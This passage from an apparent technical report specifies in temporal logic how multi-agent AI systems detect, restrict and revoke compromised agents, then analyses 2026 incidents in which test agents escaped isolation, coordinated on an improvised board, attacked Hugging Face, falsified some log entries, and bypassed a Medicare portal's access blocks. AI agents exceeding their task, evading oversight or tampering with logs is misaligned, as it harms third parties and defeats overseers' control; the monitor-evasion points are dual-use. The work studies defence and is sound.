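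A benchmark's hit rate corresponds to a weaker formula, P≤r[F missed(a)], where missed(a) becomes true if d steps pass after a takeover without a flag. With r = 0.1, the formula allows the classifier to miss one attack in ten, if attackers use each method as often as the model assumes. But an attacker who has found the 10% of attacks that the classifier misses will use only those. A Markov decision process models this by leaving the attacker's choices open, and the bound must then hold for every strategy. A single undetectable strategy therefore reduces the guaranteed probability of detection to zero.

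The sentinel's score of 100 out of 100 on data exfiltration implies, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 3% on messages produced in the same way. This bound does not apply to messages that an attacker writes after studying the sentinel.

False alarms are easier to bound than misses. The calibration by Sadhuka and colleagues needs only good runs, and healthy agents don't try to set off the alarm. An attacker can disturb this bound only by influencing what healthy agents read or do. A corresponding bound on misses would require a sample of future attacks. Even the bound on false alarms stops holding when the tasks change, as happened when AcMAS moved to new ones.

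A model checker covers every run of its model, including runs that no test sampled. But ProbGuard learns its model from recorded runs, so the model may have no path for an attack that produces unfamiliar behaviour.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose SecMAS, a defence that does not identify or isolate malicious agents. It gives the same task to a group of agents and selects the answer most similar to the others. In tests with two malicious agents out of ten, attacks almost never succeeded, even when Wang and colleagues optimised them against SecMAS. They also prove a bound that covers every answer the two malicious agents could send, far more attacks than they tested, but the guarantee is much weaker than the test results. If every honest answer has a similarity to the correct one above 1 − ε, where 1 means that the answers' numerical representations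 point in the same direction, the selected answer's similarity to the correct one is above about 1 − 10.2ε. For ε = 0.05, this guarantees a similarity of only about 0.49.

### Responses short of permanent removal

If each flag is as likely to be wrong as right, permanently revoking trust in an agent at its first flag removes too many healthy agents. A designer can choose a milder response, but any milder response changes the specification.

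*A second check.* Trust ends only if a second monitor N also flags the agent:

G(det(M,a) ∧ det(N,a) → F G ¬trust(j,a))

Suppose that N has the same error rates as M and errs independently. Both flag the compromised agent in 81% of rounds and a given healthy agent in 0.01%. Detection within three rounds has probability 0.993, about 99% of the expected double flags are correct, and a healthy agent goes 100 rounds without a double flag with probability 0.99. If N makes the same mistakes as M, adding N improves none of these figures.

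*Restriction.* The first flag can withdraw only the permissions that allow irreversible harm, such as payments:

G(det(M,a) → F≤d(¬pay(a) ∧ (¬pay(a) W cleared(a))))

A healthy agent that is falsely flagged then loses only its payments until a new check clears it. A compromised agent can still mislead the others, so this formula does not limit all the harm. Tailoring the restriction to the type of attack requires a classifier that can identify the type. Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only 8 in the right category.

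When AcMAS flags a response, it has the model regenerate the response while pulling the activations towards the prototype, with a stronger pull for larger δ. AcMAS never revokes trust in the agent, so the revocation formula fails. A suitable replacement is G(det(M,a) → (¬use(a) W corrected(a))), which prevents other agents from using a flagged response before it is corrected.

Xu and colleagues tested correction on HotPotQA, using questions that required contributions from several specialised agents. When they isolated flagged agents instead of correcting them, the share of runs that produced any answer fell from 98% to 68%. With correction, 61.9% of answers were exactly right, compared with 62.1% without an attack and 4.4% under attack without a defence. The mechanism doesn't fully explain this recovery, because the prototype is an average over earlier runs and contains nothing specific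 to the current question.

The published procedure corrects responses but does not remove false entries from an agent's memory. AcMAS must therefore check every later response separately, and any compromised response it fails to detect goes out uncorrected. Correction also assumes that the defender controls the machine running the model, since an attacker who controls it can skip the correction.

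False alarms do much less damage if flagged agents can be readmitted after a review. In the system of 100 agents, the detector flags each healthy agent about once in 100 checks. If each review takes ten steps and reliably clears healthy agents, a healthy agent is available about 91% of the time. The accuracy guarantee is then the same kind that PeerReview provides for suspicion, where distrust of a healthy agent may recur but always ends.

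The review can also clear a compromised agent by mistake. If each review independently misses 10% of compromised agents and an agent may try again after every failure, a compromised agent returns within ten reviews with probability 0.65, and eventually with probability 1. The specification should therefore limit the number of reviews or make cleared(a) depend on something other than a classifier's verdict, such as a clean reinstallation.

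## The agent incidents of 2026: how long detection and response took

After a real incident, unlike a staged test, investigators have to work out when the compromise began and who could have noticed it. Two incidents from mid-2026 can be compared with the requirement. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an OpenAI agent entered non-public areas of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

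The first incident is much better documented. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the incident as Hugging Face, the victim, understood it on July 16. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the dates for those come from OpenAI's account.

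The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page dates the Medicare portal incident to June 18. Two later dates remain unconfirmed: OpenAI's discovery of the access in August, and its notification of the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access. The calculations below use both dates provisionally.

### Hugging Face: who could observe what

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws, and intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR, about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised on a shared internal server, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in earlier runs had used similar boards since May.

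| Date | Observation | Verdict | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | None reported | Nothing reported |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Nothing |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders examined the shared server | Somebody had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
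| By July 13 | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | An attack, culprit unknown | Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its own systems | Linked to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the active runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings | OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely |

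This compromise was fairly easy to observe because the agents left messages and network traffic and caused an outage. OpenAI staff noticed some of these signs weeks before the attack. Revocation took eight days if the June 27 alert counts as a detection. Otherwise, OpenAI had the evidence but failed to conclude that a compromise had occurred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

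One reason was that nobody had pooled the evidence. One team had seen a message board in May and responders had found one in June, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know this. As with the cheated participants in two-phase commit, the group as a whole had information that the decision-makers lacked.

The restart on July 7 was a readmission. By then OpenAI had rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses, so cleared(a) was true of the server, but nobody had cleared the agents. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 ran a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier board. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of using improvised channels, which the server repairs did not address.

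### Eventually is not soon enough

Both incidents satisfy "every compromise is eventually detected". For the Medicare incident, this follows even without the August date, because an incident that nobody noticed could not appear in a database. The same is true of every documented incident, so a record of known incidents can never contain a counterexample to the formula, though it can show how long detection took.

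| Interval in the Hugging Face incident | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents' first internet access after the restart (July 8) to the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face (July 11) | 3 days 5 hours |
| From that leak to Hugging Face cutting off access | Under 3 days |
| From that leak to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| From OpenAI's alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From OpenAI's alert to the last reported shutdown of a related model | 10 days |

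The effect of a three-day deadline depends on when it starts. If it starts at the leak, Hugging Face meets it and OpenAI misses it by more than five days. If it starts at the forbidden internet access, OpenAI would have had to reach a verdict about four and a half hours before the leak. That could have prevented the attack if OpenAI had then stopped the agents within those few hours.

The revocation delay depends on whether *a* refers to a single run or a model. For a single run, OpenAI's response began within hours of the alert. For a model, the response took much longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the main model's family were shut down by July 23. It stopped training and inference for that model and its derivatives on July 25, and found and shut down one more version on July 29. About 5% of the attacking agents ran a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in public use. OpenAI had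 switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

A log of the attack could also wrongly suggest that revocation had succeeded. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, though it suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. OpenAI's alert came a week later. The drop in activity is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone's detection worked.

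### Finding the attack, finding the culprit and telling the victim

On July 16, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on or who operated them. It could block them from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from attacking somebody else, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

The formula att(a,v) means that agent a has attacked v, and alarm(v) means that v has concluded that somebody attacked it. The formula blame(o,a,v) means that a's operator o has concluded that a attacked v, and told(o,v) means that o has informed v.

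| Requirement | Formula | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim detects the attack | G(att(a,v) → F≤d₁ alarm(v)) | Under 3 days | Unknown |
| The operator identifies the culprit | G(att(a,v) → F≤d₂ blame(o,a,v)) | 9 days | 44 to 74 days, if in August |
| The operator tells the victim | G(blame(o,a,v) → F≤d₃ told(o,v)) | Same day | 10 to 40 days, if the dates are right |

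The second formula resembles culprit detectability in the KSL protocol, except that the party able to stop the culprit must be the one to identify it. At Hugging Face, satisfying the formula required evidence from both companies. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with a third party. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account in its own investigation. The companies had been in touch three days earlier, on July 17, but OpenAI was then asking, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data.

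The general requirement omits notification. Its formulas cover only the agents inside a system, so an operator who detects a compromised agent, stops it and tells nobody satisfies all of them. The victim may still need to act, because if the agent has copied a password or a private file, only the owner can change the password or warn the people whose data it was. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, so it mainly learned from OpenAI's notice who was responsible. An organisation that had not detected the intrusion would have depended entirely on the notice to learn of it.

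The third formula also has a gap. Its deadline starts to run only when the operator assigns blame, so an operator who never investigates can't violate it. A combined deadline, G(att(a,v) → F≤d told(o,v)), closes the gap, and the 84 days in the Medicare case would be measured against it. An operator may not be certain at first, so notice should be due on reasonable suspicion, with the findings to follow.

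Each victim needs its own instance of these formulas. In the July attack, agents also used an account on another company's storage service and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face contacted Modal on July 13, a week before OpenAI identified the culprit. OpenAI says in its report that it worked with affected third parties, but doesn't say when it told the owner of the storage account.

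### Were these agents compromised?

No outsider took over the agents in either incident. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's position that its models had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The word "compromised" may seem wrong here because in ordinary security language it suggests an intruder.

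comp(a) says only that agent a no longer follows its assigned behaviour, and the ExploitGym agents meet that definition. Their instructions allowed one specified vulnerability in one target. METR found agents writing in their own reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Intent doesn't enter into it, since Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines either way. Limiting comp(a) to takeovers would also make detection harder to specify, because a monitor would need to establish *why* an agent deviated before it could raise an alarm.

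The right response to an alarm depends on the cause. After a takeover, engineers can replace the agent with a clean copy. This doesn't help if the model deviates by itself, because a clean copy has the same tendencies. The operator then has to retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. PeerReview-style replay would not have exposed these agents, because they were running exactly the models OpenAI had given them.

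Unlike a takeover, a tendency can develop gradually and may have no clear starting time. OpenAI found that probing of infrastructure outside the task became more common during one training run. In such cases, any start date for comp(a) is partly a choice, and the specification should set it at the first forbidden action.

The distinction between takeover and self-caused deviation is unclear when agents influence one another. According to OpenAI, one cause of the incident was messages that led other agents away from their goals. METR counted 533 agents on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. An agent that was working on its task until it read the board was influenced from outside, but not by a human attacker.

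The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicines and reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks. Whether it departed from its assigned behaviour depends on how that behaviour was specified. If the assignment was only to find the figures, the agent was still doing its job. The specification has to include respect for other people's access controls as part of every task.

### What the recommended controls would observe

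After the incident, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write while working, with the goal of covering every workload that has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders who cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false are expected to pause the activity. Roughly, with time in minutes:

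G(page(a) → F≤30(false_alarm(a) ∨ paused(a)))

Both time limits start after a monitor has noticed something, so they shorten the revocation delay but not the detection delay. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the assessment itself and already knew what to look for. The agents METR studied also made little effort to hide their reasoning, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer that they did not expect to read it. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might write less openly.

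Monitoring the channels between agents would have supplied a different kind of evidence. OpenAI gives its models an official collaboration tool, but a monitor on that tool alone would have missed the improvised board. The rule therefore has to cover every shared service where one agent can leave something for another. A monitor on the server would not have needed to understand the messages, because 53 agents that should have had no contact with one another posted 1,188 of them in the first three hours, more than two days before the attack. OpenAI's new escalation rules list unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger.

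Tracing the origin of instructions would show whether an agent was acting for its user or for another agent. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent. A gate for instructions could read

G(follow(j,m) → authorised(origin(m)))

where follow(j,m) means that agent j acts on message m. Names on the board could not support such a rule because any agent could use any name. After a case of mistaken identity on July 13, the agents began to sign messages themselves, and at least 19 of them published keys. A signature of this kind shows that two messages have the same author, but not that the author had any authority to give orders.

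METR traced almost all the messages it sampled to the agents that wrote them, but only afterwards, with six days on OpenAI's premises and about $400,000 worth of computing credits. A monitor could use a message's origin in time only if the system recorded it accurately when the message was sent. METR found small-scale falsified entries in about 7% of its transcripts, while OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two may be referring to different logs, but a monitor that relies on falsified entries could be misled, just as a spacecraft alarm could be by a forged sensor reading.

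None of this peer monitoring would help with an agent that deviates alone. In the Medicare case, the telling observation would have been the portal's refusals. The portal's operator could see refused requests, and OpenAI could in principle see them in the agent's tool calls. If refused(a,s) means that site s has refused agent a, a monitor could enforce

G(refused(a,s) → (¬access(a,s) W approved(a,s)))

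so that after a refusal the agent stays away from the restricted area until a person with the authority to do so approves another attempt. A violation would give the operator a verdict on the day of the access, and with it a date from which to count the deadline for telling the victim.
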